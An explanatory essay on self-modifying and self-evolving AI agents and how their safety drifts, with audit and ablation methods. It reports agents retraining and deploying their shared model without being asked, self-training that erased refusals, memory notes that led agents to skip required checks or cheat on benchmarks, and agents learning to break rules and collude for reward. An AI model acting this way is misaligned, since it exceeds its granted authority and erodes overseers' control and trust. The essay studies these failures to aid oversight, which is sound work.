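Researchers designed all these systems to improve themselves. The security company Irregular instead tested whether an ordinary coding agent would retrain its own model when nobody had asked it to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) covers open-weights models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Companies that run such a model themselves often use it for several jobs.

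Irregular ran two instances of one model, both loaded from the same saved copy of its weights. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests, such as subtracting 1.09 from a rating and storing the result as a new column, into a query language called kelp. Irregular had invented kelp, so the model could not have learned it from its original training data. The application scored 0% on held-out test queries.

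The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools, the model's weights and the tools to deploy a new model. It could have repaired the software around the model, but it identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of the task) and deployed the new version. The application and every later instance of the agent then ran on the new model.

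Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They completed the full update less reliably than they proposed it, which gives a person a chance to step in. But this is a weak safeguard, because a more capable model may well complete the update.

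Irregular also examined side effects. An updated model could absorb sensitive information from the training material and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, so a repair to one query tool could make an unrelated assistant answer requests it used to decline.

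Irregular's result shows that a harmless instruction is enough to lead a coding agent to train a model, since training is another way to make a failing test pass. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary companies, because Irregular gave the agent access to everything it needed.

### Repeated tuning or recursive improvement?

A system that improves itself many times does not necessarily get better at improving itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement for gains that strengthen a system's capacity to produce further gains. The survey sets out criteria for task gains, retained abilities and better update procedures. It also looks for tests independent of the system, controls on resources, transfer to other settings and evaluation over several rounds.

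An experiment can test these criteria by having successive versions of an agent each improve the same standard starting agent, with the same model, time and budget, and scoring the results on fresh test tasks. If versions 0, 10 and 20 each raise the starting agent's score by five points, the system is only tuning repeatedly, even if its own score has risen from 20% to 50%. If they raise it by five, eight and twelve points, the system's earlier improvements are helping it make larger ones. If they raise it by five, eight and nine, this is still happening, but with diminishing returns.

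The comparison runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine come close to this test. Modified agents were better editors than the original agent, which is some evidence for recursive improvement. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that a higher coding score indicates a better ability to self-improve, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine tracks an agent's descendants because these abilities can differ. AIDE², a system from July 2026 that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, is less encouraging. According to the website icompaas, it took 100 such steps in eight days and rejected about 90% of proposals, but its developers declined to claim that the improved agent was lastingly better at making improvements.

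Wu and colleagues similarly conclude from the field as a whole that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. Existing studies have not shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's statements are consistent with this, although they concern a whole laboratory. In October 2026 the lab reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that models help researchers design, train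 and debug their successors. 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, also reports his assurance that human supervision will not disappear entirely. Both statements can be true, since AI may contribute to every new model without making each round faster than the last. Neither includes a comparison of successive improvers, which would settle the matter.

### Four kinds of access to check

An investigator can learn most of what matters by checking what the agent can access, regardless of its instructions. The best way is to log in to a copy of the system with the agent's account and try each action.

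The investigator should check whether the agent's account can read, copy or overwrite the model's weights. Write access alone may be enough for an agent to change its model, because the 27-billion-parameter model changed itself without a training run. The investigator should record a hash of the weights and, after each restart, compare it with a hash of the files the server loads. If several services share the model, the list should name them all.

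The tools for retraining a model include training software, powerful processors and outside services that fine-tune models for a fee. An agent that can install programs may add missing tools, as the Bau Lab agents did when they needed email. Testing whether the agent can start a small training run is therefore more reliable than checking which software is installed.

An agent that can't overwrite the current model may still be able to save a new one elsewhere and change the setting that determines which file the server loads. Some systems load the newest version automatically, so permission to save a model is in effect permission to deploy it. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate even though nobody has authorised the combination. It recommends controls on whether the agent may modify the model at all, and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

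The **evaluator** includes the test tasks, the correct answers, the scoring code, the pass mark and, for systems with an archive, the rules for keeping agents. Read access to it can be as damaging as write access. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* describes a setup that left the hidden solutions in the Git history of the agent's working folder, and the developers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem. If a model does the judging, it should be a separate copy that the agent can't replace.

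A trial shows which of its permitted actions an agent tends to take. The investigator can repeat Irregular's task on an isolated copy, once with an easy repair available in the application and once without, and should count proposals to retrain, training runs and completed replacements separately. If an agent often proposes retraining but never completes it, the investigator should repeat the trial whenever a stronger model becomes available.

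## Measuring whether safety declines as an agent changes

To test whether an agent becomes less safe as it changes, researchers can compare two copies saved before it has learned anything. They freeze one and let the other evolve on ordinary tasks. At fixed intervals, they give both the same safety tests, such as harmful requests the agent should refuse or risky actions it should confirm with the user. If only the evolving copy gets worse, its changes are the likely cause.

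### The frozen twin

Safety scores can change for reasons unrelated to evolution. A company may update the model behind its service, or a tester may replace the model that judges the answers. The scores of the evolving copy and the unchanged copy would then shift together, and the tester would know not to attribute the change to the agent's memory.

Comparing an agent with a twin doesn't always show whether the agent became less safe over time. In one experiment in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with and without memory handled the same stream of emails, and those with memory gave more unsafe responses in total. But the emails also changed over time, so a steep rise in the running total of unsafe responses could have come from the agent getting worse or the emails getting harder. The next experiment therefore used the same test prompts each time, with snapshots of the agent's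 memory from different points in the stream.

The tests must not become part of the agent's experience. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) switches off evolution during safety tests and never shows the agent its safety scores. Testers can also run the tests on a copy of each snapshot and delete the copy afterwards.

The component that a study allows to evolve largely determines which models the study can cover. Memory experiments need only ordinary model calls, so they can include the strongest commercial models. Self-training requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power, so most evidence on it comes from small open models. Letting one component evolve at a time makes results easier to interpret, but it misses harm that arises when components interact, such as when a new memory leads the agent to misuse a new tool.

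Standard sets of harmful requests are quick to run and let researchers compare results, but they mostly measure what a model writes. Tests on a simulated computer are closer to real use but take much longer. Shao and colleagues used only 140 of the 492 tasks in one such benchmark.

Most studies use another model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. Shao and colleagues checked their judge against doctoral students with expertise in safety. In one experiment, the judge and the students disagreed on at most two of 40 cases for each agent. In another, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72 for one agent and 0.82 for the other. When a model judge compares two transcripts, their order can affect the verdict, so *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score each pair in both orders and averages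 the results.

### Tests of all four components

Shao and colleagues published their tests of all four components in September 2025. They used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5. The table gives one result for each component, along with the effect of a simple countermeasure.

| Component | Agent | Safety test | Before | After | With countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
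| Model | Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | 400 harmful requests | 64.0% safe | 59.5% safe | 62.75% safe |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 requests for malicious code | 99.4% refused | 54.4% refused | 66.9% refused |
| Tools | Qwen3-235B packaging outside code | 371 projects with hidden malicious code | not measured | 7.3% refused | 69.0% refused |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | 160 requests for malicious code | 36.3% refused | 5.6% refused | 13.1% refused |

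For the model component, Shao and colleagues tested published models before and after self-training. Four Absolute Zero models each became less safe on all three general sets of harmful requests. In the two that specialised in code, the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety fell gradually. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks it sets itself, completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of tests before training and 55.3% after.

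The Absolute Zero models were not very safe to begin with, whereas Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from three models that had learned to follow instructions and refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, they refused only about 70–75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. These models, too, are old and small, with one to four billion parameters.

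In a test by Shao and colleagues, the coding agent SE-Agent became less safe after building up a memory of ordinary work. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then added these strategies to the prompt and asked for malicious code. The agent refused 87 of 160 requests, compared with 159 before, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

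However, the two prompts also differed in their instructions. Both told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, but the one with memories also encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. The 45-point drop therefore combines the effects of the memories and the added instruction. A third run with the same instruction and irrelevant memories would have separated them. The countermeasure also suggests that the prompt's wording matters, since telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate by 12.5 points without reducing its coding score.

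In another memory experiment, researchers wrote records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. The records favoured actions that pleased customers but harmed those customers or the company. In one run of 40 cases, the judge found that GPT-5 had acted unsafely in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. It found no unsafe actions by any model without memory. But the judge had to decide whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If it applied the same question to agents without memory, their score of zero was almost guaranteed. Because the researchers wrote the records, the experiment also can't show how often an agent would acquire such a memory by itself.

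The refund agent described earlier comes from a version of the experiment in which memory accumulated on its own. The agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test queries every ten rounds. Its unsafe rate was stable until round 60, when it jumped. The logs included a recent case in which the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

The tool experiments had no frozen copy of the agent for comparison. Agents first did a harmless task for which they might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive file, and then a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. This rate is worrying, but it doesn't show that safety declined, because an agent that wrote fresh code each time might have made the same mistakes. In the test with outside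 code, agents had to turn software projects into tools and almost never noticed the malicious parts. Adding a sentence that asked them to check for danger raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%, so agents often failed because they didn't check.

For the workflow component, AFlow searched over 20 rounds for a better way to solve programming problems. The workflow it selected generated three answers and combined them. The rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% with the original single step to 83.1% with this workflow, even though the change looks harmless.

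Shao and colleagues also compared memory and workflow evolution on the same model and concluded that workflow evolution did more damage, but their results don't clearly show this. The model's refusal rate fell by 31 points from 36.3% in the workflow experiment and by 34 points from 46.3% in the memory experiment. Because the starting rates were so far apart, each experiment needs its own frozen twin.

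None of the countermeasures restored safety to its original level when there was a baseline for comparison. The extra safety training for the Absolute Zero model produced only 13 more safe answers out of 400, which could easily be due to chance.

### Hundreds of harmless tasks

An agent may learn bad habits from bad examples. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ruled out this cause in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026) by letting agents learn only from harmless tasks. They studied seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the agents' memory changed, not the models' weights.

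The first set of agents built a memory from past tasks, and this memory then stayed fixed. Every model carried out more harmful tasks with the memory than without it on all three benchmarks, 21 comparisons in total. GPT-4o carried out 50 of 100 harmful browser tasks, up from 37 without the memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23, up from 17. In a simulated household, where an agent might damage property or start a fire, the share of harmful tasks Claude carried out rose from 30.1% to 39.0%.

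The second set kept adding memories while they worked, and Zhao and colleagues tested them every 10 or 20 tasks. Unsafe actions rose sharply, then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. The effect was larger when the software retrieved more memories for each task. Because testing this often was expensive, the web agents learned from only 106 of the 812 tasks.

To see what happens later, Zhao and colleagues ran one agent, based on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps. Its unsafe rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This is thin evidence for the continuing decline in safety they describe, because three percentage points on a 657-case test are about 20 answers, and two versions with the same true rate could differ by that much through chance. The run does support the claim that the agent didn't recover, but it can't show whether safety would keep falling over thousands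 of steps.

In real use, some requests will be harmful. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents memories of carrying out harmful tasks, the agents became less safe. Memories of refusing such tasks kept unsafe actions down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that refuses everything would therefore get a top score in a study that counts only unsafe actions.

### Models of late 2026

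Newer models often start out safer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compares successive generations on matched tasks without letting them evolve. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted in 227 situations in which testers had compromised Opus 4.6, while only seven situations compromised Opus 4.8 but not Opus 4.6. Old results may therefore overstate how unsafe a new agent is before it evolves, and they can't be used to predict how much it will change.

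*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in November 2026 with six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user replied that there was no need to keep asking. The agent saved a note about this, and a fresh session loaded the note before a simulated high-stakes task, such as a payment run. Without the note, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the required check in fewer than 1% of cases. With the note, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66–81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks.

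A model can resist one such effect but not another. Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rate barely changed. But after users complained about uncritical feedback, Fable 5's notes led it to report flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes. Liang and colleagues chose interactions likely to mislead the agent later, so these figures measure the models' vulnerability, not how quickly they would drift in ordinary use.

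Das and colleagues let assistants based on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna evolve over sequences of office and household tasks. The evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their frozen copies failed none. This 44-point gap is partly due to how the tests were chosen, because the software kept rewriting test tasks in search of ones that the evolved agent failed and the frozen one passed. Across all 3,435 attempts with the candidate tasks, evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and frozen agents 833 times (24%). This 8-point gap is still far too large to be chance, but it also comes from tasks that the software wrote while looking for failures.

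Some studies have found no decline. In *Membrane* (2026), a safety filter with an evolving memory of harmful and harmless requests blocked 89.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 89.5% without the memory, and wrongly refused far fewer harmless ones. This shows that learning doesn't have to make a system less safe, but the memory was built for safety, and an agent learning to finish tasks might still become less safe. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes two frontier models that remembered a value from an earlier session but declined to act on it because they couldn't tell whether anyone had authorised it. That observation comes from 50 episodes in one domain.

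The late-2026 evidence is mostly about memory, instructions and skills. The measurements above for self-training and automatic workflow search still come from older models. Even Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 already have successors, so anyone planning to deploy an agent needs to repeat the test on the model the agent will use.

### How many tests are enough?

The refund experiment had ten test queries at each checkpoint. Suppose three of the ten answers are unsafe. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that are compatible with this result:

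(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of unsafe answers, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. With three unsafe answers in ten tests (p = 0.3, n = 10), the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If an earlier version gave no unsafe answers in ten tests, its interval runs from 0% to 28%. The two intervals overlap, and a change from zero to three unsafe answers is weak evidence that the agent got worse.

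Rare failures need many more tests. If a is the unsafe rate before evolution and b the rate after it, the number of test cases needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (b − a)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% requires 7.84 × 0.0574 / 0.0016, or about 280 cases per version. With 11 checkpoints and two copies, the study needs 6,160 test runs. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 500 hours to judge them all.

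Small losses are a particular problem because they add up. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1% of its safety compliance per generation, or about 40% after 50 generations. If it starts at 95%, by the formula above, detecting the first loss would take about 9,000 tests per version, while detecting the total loss after 50 generations would take only about 20. Testers should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the one before it.

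Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing one main comparison in advance or by setting a stricter threshold for each checkpoint.

Giving the evolved and frozen copies of an agent the same tests makes a study more sensitive, because the researchers can ignore tests on which the copies agree. Das and colleagues found 514 tasks that only the evolved agent failed and 242 that only the frozen one failed. If evolution had no effect, the two counts should be close to equal.

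More test questions can't make up for testing only one evolved agent. Two agents that begin alike may save different lessons, so putting 280 questions to one reveals little about the other. When Duan and colleagues let simple programs in small grid worlds update themselves for ten generations, safety degraded in about 30% of runs. At that rate, a study would miss the problem about 70% of the time with one run and about 17% of the time with five.

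### How a study can mislead

Without a frozen copy of the agent for comparison, researchers may blame evolution for failures that would have happened anyway. In tests by Das and colleagues, the evolved agent failed 1,105 candidate tasks, but the frozen agent also failed 591 of them. Testing only the evolved agent would have more than doubled the apparent harm from evolution.

An agent can also learn to recognise its tests. If its memory keeps harmful test requests and its refusals, it may keep refusing similar requests while becoming less careful with others. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues never tested their agents on the harmful tasks that had gone into memory. Testers should also hold some tests back until the end. If an agent passes 95% of the familiar tests but only 80% of equally difficult new ones, its score on the familiar tests is no longer a good guide to its safety.

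Memories make the prompt longer, and a long prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the memories with extra system instructions of about the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks originally, 51% with memories and 38% with the longer instructions. Across five models on this benchmark, memories raised the rate by 5 to 16 percentage points, and longer instructions raised it by at most 3. This is good evidence that the content of the memories matters. But the extra text expanded on the original instructions, including any safety requirements, so it may have made the agents more careful. Irrelevant text of the same length would be a cleaner control.

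A single final score doesn't show when or how quickly safety declined. Safety fell gradually in the self-training runs, early in Zhao and colleagues' memory runs, and suddenly in the refund experiment. The refund agent would have passed a final test at round 50. An average can also stay flat while the agent improves on some tests and fails others that it used to pass. For this reason, *SAGE* (2026), a method for deciding which changes an agent may keep, compares results item by item. On one mathematics benchmark, a simpler rule based on overall scores accepted edits that made the agent fail 36.5% of the items it could already solve.

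An agent may also score as safe only because it is incompetent. If it agrees to a harmful request but formats its commands wrongly, it does no damage, so many tests count it as safe. Once it learns the right format from its memory, it seems to have become less safe. Zhao and colleagues had people examine household tasks on which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, better formatting was the main cause in 38.9% of them. The agent can now do harm that it couldn't do before, but its willingness to refuse may not have changed, so testers should record refusals, failed attempts and completed harm separately.

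## Finding out why safety declines

If an evolving copy of an agent fails more safety tests than a frozen copy, evolution has made the agent less safe. The comparison doesn't show how, and the right fix depends on the cause. Emptying the memory won't help if training has removed a refusal from the weights, and retraining the model may be wasted effort if a single note in memory is causing the problem. Researchers have suggested four main explanations, and several may apply to the same agent.

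### Training that overwrites refusals

A model uses the same weights for many abilities, so training that improves one can damage another. If the training tasks never include a harmful request, training never rewards the model for refusing one. This would be consistent with the drop in refusal rates that Shao and colleagues measured after self-training.

If overwriting is the cause, the decline should remain after the researcher clears the agent's memory and disappear after the researcher restores the original weights. Overwriting can't explain every decline, because the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied became less safe even though their weights never changed.

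When the weights do change, training may damage refusals as a side effect, or the reward for finishing tasks may teach the model to comply. Testing a model before and after training can't distinguish these causes. A researcher could train another copy on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but assign the rewards at random. If this copy loses its refusals too, the side effect is enough to explain the loss.

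### Memories of getting things done

Lin and colleagues argue that a memory selected only for task performance gradually loses its warnings. For example, the refund agent might have one note about offering refunds early, which earns five-star ratings every day, and another about checking whether the customer has claimed before, which prevents losses that nobody records. Software that ranks notes by reward will delete the note about checking first, and later versions of the agent won't inherit it. This argument is based on how such memories work and still needs to be tested by measuring which notes disappear.

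A memory can also make an agent more likely to act even when nothing has been lost from it. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments learned only from harmless tasks, so their memories consisted largely of advice on how to get things done. Annotators identified the main cause of each newly unsafe response on browser tasks. Depending on the model, they attributed 39–57% of cases to general instructions for completing a task, 30–61% to steps that were harmless in themselves but dangerous in the new situation, and the rest to better formatting. The test had only 100 tasks, so each percentage is based on few cases, and the annotators inferred the causes from the transcripts.

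Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen3-32B's output. The memories had a strong influence throughout the model's layers, while the influence of extra instructions of the same length faded in the later layers. The model was clearly using the memories, but memories that made it safer could produce the same pattern.

Changing what the memory contains is a better test. Including examples of refusals limited unsafe actions, even when the memory also held examples of carrying out harmful tasks. This supports the idea that the balance between acting and refusing matters.

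### Notes that gain authority

A note can be sound where the agent wrote it and dangerous elsewhere. One example is the note from a minor chore that led Liang and colleagues' agents to skip checks before high-stakes tasks. Chen and colleagues call this a promotion, because evidence from one episode takes on a more lasting, general or powerful role. They consider a promotion safe only if four conditions hold:

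- the agent has authorisation for the new use;
- the note's restrictions still hold in the new setting;
- the agent has not discarded evidence against the note;
- it remains possible to trace the note to its source.

Chen and colleagues present unsafe promotion as one possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

If promotion is the cause, the same words should do more or less harm depending on where the agent thinks they came from and what they apply to. AuthMemBench, a benchmark described in the survey, keeps a claim and the later task fixed and varies only the authority of the source. It shows that condensing a memory can preserve a statement but lose whether it was a fact about the user, an observation or a standing instruction.

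A researcher can test an agent that has already evolved by restoring the missing conditions. The note from the chore would state that the user was talking only about deleting an old to-do file. If the agent starts checking payments again, the missing condition was probably the cause. If it doesn't, a general bias towards action becomes a more likely explanation.

### Small lapses that pay

An agent may also learn to break rules. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarded violations make further violations more likely, until breaking the rule becomes the agent's normal behaviour.

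The researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which following a rule puts the agent at a disadvantage. For example, a baker is allowed to buy flour only from Store A, although Store B is cheaper. None of the rules concerns morality or safety, so self-interest is the only reason to break them. The researchers then trained copies of two small open models to follow rules, using two methods. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the average.

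Each version then faced 64 new prompts over six rounds. Its weights stayed fixed, but from the second round the prompt included its earlier choices and their results. Breaking the rule always brought a larger reward. The table shows the share of choices that broke the rule.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | 46.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with DPO | 29.7% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
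| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 23.4% | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 64.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 18.8% | 35.9% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO | 7.8% | 15.6% | 20.3% |

These figures come from the paper's first version, which Han and colleagues revised in February 2026.

All six versions broke the rule more often by the end, but it is less clear that they passed a tipping point. Most of the averages rise gradually after the second round, and the best version still followed the rule in about four out of five cases. But an average can also rise gradually when individual agents change suddenly, if a few more of them switch permanently in each round. Researchers would have to follow each agent separately to see this. They would also need a control in which following the rule brings more reward, because four of the six versions changed most when a history first appeared in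 the prompt.

A second experiment comes closer to such a control. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by a factor of 1.2, and if too few did, it shrank by a factor of 0.8. An agent that stayed out kept its capital unchanged. If p is the chance that enough others join, colluding pays on average when

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1

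which means that p must be above one half. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the original agents colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion became more common when it required two or four agents and often fell almost to zero when it required six or eight.

This is the best evidence for the explanation, since the agents drifted towards whatever had worked. Neither overwritten refusals nor a general bias towards action would predict that collusion would fall after it failed. Han and colleagues also found that, with a threshold of four, all the GRPO agents colluded again after one success. But groups that succeeded in the first round may have had scenarios that encouraged collusion anyway. Assigning the first success or failure at random would remove this problem.

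### The argument that decline is inevitable

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that no society of agents can be isolated, keep evolving and remain constantly safe at the same time. The argument has one part about information and another about rare behaviours.

It starts with a reference distribution, π*, which gives the probability that each possible output would have under an ideal safety standard. P(t) gives the corresponding probabilities for the society in round t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far P(t) is from the standard:

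D(π* ‖ P(t)) = Σ π*(z) · log(π*(z) / P(t)(z))

The sum runs over all possible outputs z. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large if the society rarely produces outputs that are common under the standard. Nobody can write down π* for all text, but a made-up example with three responses to a harmful request shows how the measure works.

| | Plain refusal | Refusal with advice | Compliance | Divergence |
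|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 |
| Agent at the start | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Agent that often complies | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 |
| Agent that nearly always gives a plain refusal | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 |

Next comes the isolation condition. If Θ(t) is the state of all the agents in round t, the society is isolated when

P(Θ(t+1) | Θ(t), π*) = P(Θ(t+1) | Θ(t))

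In words, once we know the agents' present state, knowing the safety standard tells us nothing more about their next state. The standard influenced the agents when developers first trained them, but no new information about it arrives. In each round, the agents produce data D and learn only from those data, which gives a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before:

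π* → Θ(0) → D(1) → Θ(1) → D(2) → Θ(2) → …

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t))

I is mutual information, which measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another. Someone who didn't know which of several safety standards the developers had used could try to work it out by examining the agents. The inequality means that this can't get easier from one round to the next, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a word missing from the first copy.

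The second part explains why information might be lost. If a safe behaviour A has probability P(t)(A), the chance that it never appears among N samples is

(1 − P(t)(A))^N

A behaviour that occurs on average once in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Wang and colleagues assume that if neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears, training on those samples tends to make it rarer. It is then more likely to be absent from the next round. Refusals could disappear this way if the agents never ask each other for anything harmful.

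### Where the argument falls short

The inequality rules out an increase in information but allows the amount to stay the same. For example, a society that learns only new chess openings and stores them in a separate memory may still refuse every request it refused before.

Information about the standard is also different from obedience to it. If every agent reversed all its decisions about which requests to accept, an observer could still work out the original standard, although the agents would be completely unsafe. An agent that starts with a good description of the rules but follows them badly could also get closer to the standard through practice, without any new information.

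The step from information to behaviour therefore depends on the assumption about rare behaviours. That assumption is plausible given what happened to refusals during self-training, but the rate of loss has to be measured for each system. Larger samples also help, since 10,000 samples would almost certainly include the behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. The formal result applies only if parts of the safe behaviour have already become that rare. Its corollary is that isolated evolution "typically" leads to decline, which is a weaker claim than impossibility.

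Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues count a collapse into a few safe responses as a loss of safety, because the collapse increases the divergence. In the example above, the agent that nearly always gives a plain refusal scores far worse than the one that complies with 30% of harmful requests. A rising divergence may therefore mean that the agents have become repetitive rather than dangerous.

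An isolated society could also keep a frozen copy of its original members and check each update against it. The copy is part of the society's state, so using it adds no outside information about π*. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing agents with the original model and returning them to an earlier version when they drift too far. Such checks might slow learning, but the proof doesn't show that they must fail.

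Their experiment only partly tests the argument. They let small societies of agents based on Qwen3-8B evolve for 20 rounds, using weight training in one version and a shared memory in the other. They then gave the agents 50 harmful requests designed to get past their refusals. With weight training, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and attacks succeeded more often. With memory, the attack success rate rose more slowly, but accuracy on a test of 817 factual questions fell faster.

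These results fit a decline in safety, but the attacks were already getting harmful answers at the start, when the score was 3.6. The experiment also had no otherwise identical society with outside correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the change. The memory version differs from the proof, which assumes that agents fit their weights to the society's output.

The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was far from isolated. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of its viral stories. *Agents in the Wild* reports a 21-to-1 ratio of pro-human to anti-human sentiment there.

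Deployed agents are exposed to users, tools and outside tests, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. It still supports the narrower conclusion that a society of agents can't reliably recover a safety rule from its own output once every agent and saved copy has lost it. Evolution doesn't preserve safety automatically, so someone has to protect the original information or keep supplying it.

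Contact with the outside world helps only if it provides the right information. The refund agent talks to customers all day, but their ratings don't show what the shop can afford. The agents in Han and colleagues' experiments also received outside feedback, but it rewarded them for breaking rules.

### Ablations to run

In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one part of a system to find out what that part does. The first ablation to run on an evolved agent is to swap some of its evolved parts for the originals. Suppose the original agent, which has an empty memory, refuses 95% of harmful requests. With evolved weights and an empty memory it refuses 85%, and with original weights and the evolved memory it refuses 80%. If the two losses added up, the fully evolved agent would refuse 70%. If it refuses only 55%, the additional 15-point drop comes from the evolved weights and memory acting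 together.

The next ablations change the memory and leave the weights alone. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Change to the memory | Overwritten refusals | Bias towards action | Notes that gained authority | Rewarded lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Decline remains | Decline disappears | Decline disappears | Decline disappears |
| Shuffle notes between tasks | Remains | Remains | Shrinks | Unclear |
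| Shuffle ratings between notes | Remains | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |
| Keep only failures | Remains | Shrinks | Unclear | Shrinks |
| Restore each note's conditions | Remains | Remains | Shrinks | Remains |

Removing an agent's memory just before a test shows whether the harm is stored there now. To find out whether memory caused the decline, the researcher has to evolve new copies of the agent without memory from the start. The two tests can give different results if the agent also trains its model, because lessons from the memory may already have reached the weights.

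The two kinds of shuffling separate the content of the notes from their link to a task or reward. The first gives the agent notes from other tasks, with the usual length and style. The second leaves the notes in place but shuffles their ratings, so a refund that earned five stars may now carry one. Shuffling the ratings works only if the agent sees them or the software uses them to select notes. If the ratings have already shaped the notes, the researcher has to shuffle the ratings while the agent is still evolving.

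Researchers who keep only failures in an agent's memory must decide what counts as a failure. If the agent rightly refused a refund and the customer left a one-star rating, the software may have saved the refusal as a failure. A memory full of such cases would discourage the agent from being cautious. Researchers should therefore separate failed tasks from safety failures and compare each set with an equal number of successes.

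Removing notes one at a time can also mislead researchers. In the EvoBreak study, Chen and colleagues describe individually harmless experiences that became harmful in combination. If two notes cause damage only together, removing either one repairs the agent, so the removed note looks like the sole cause. Removing one note changes nothing if the other is enough to cause the damage by itself. Researchers therefore need to remove notes in groups as well.

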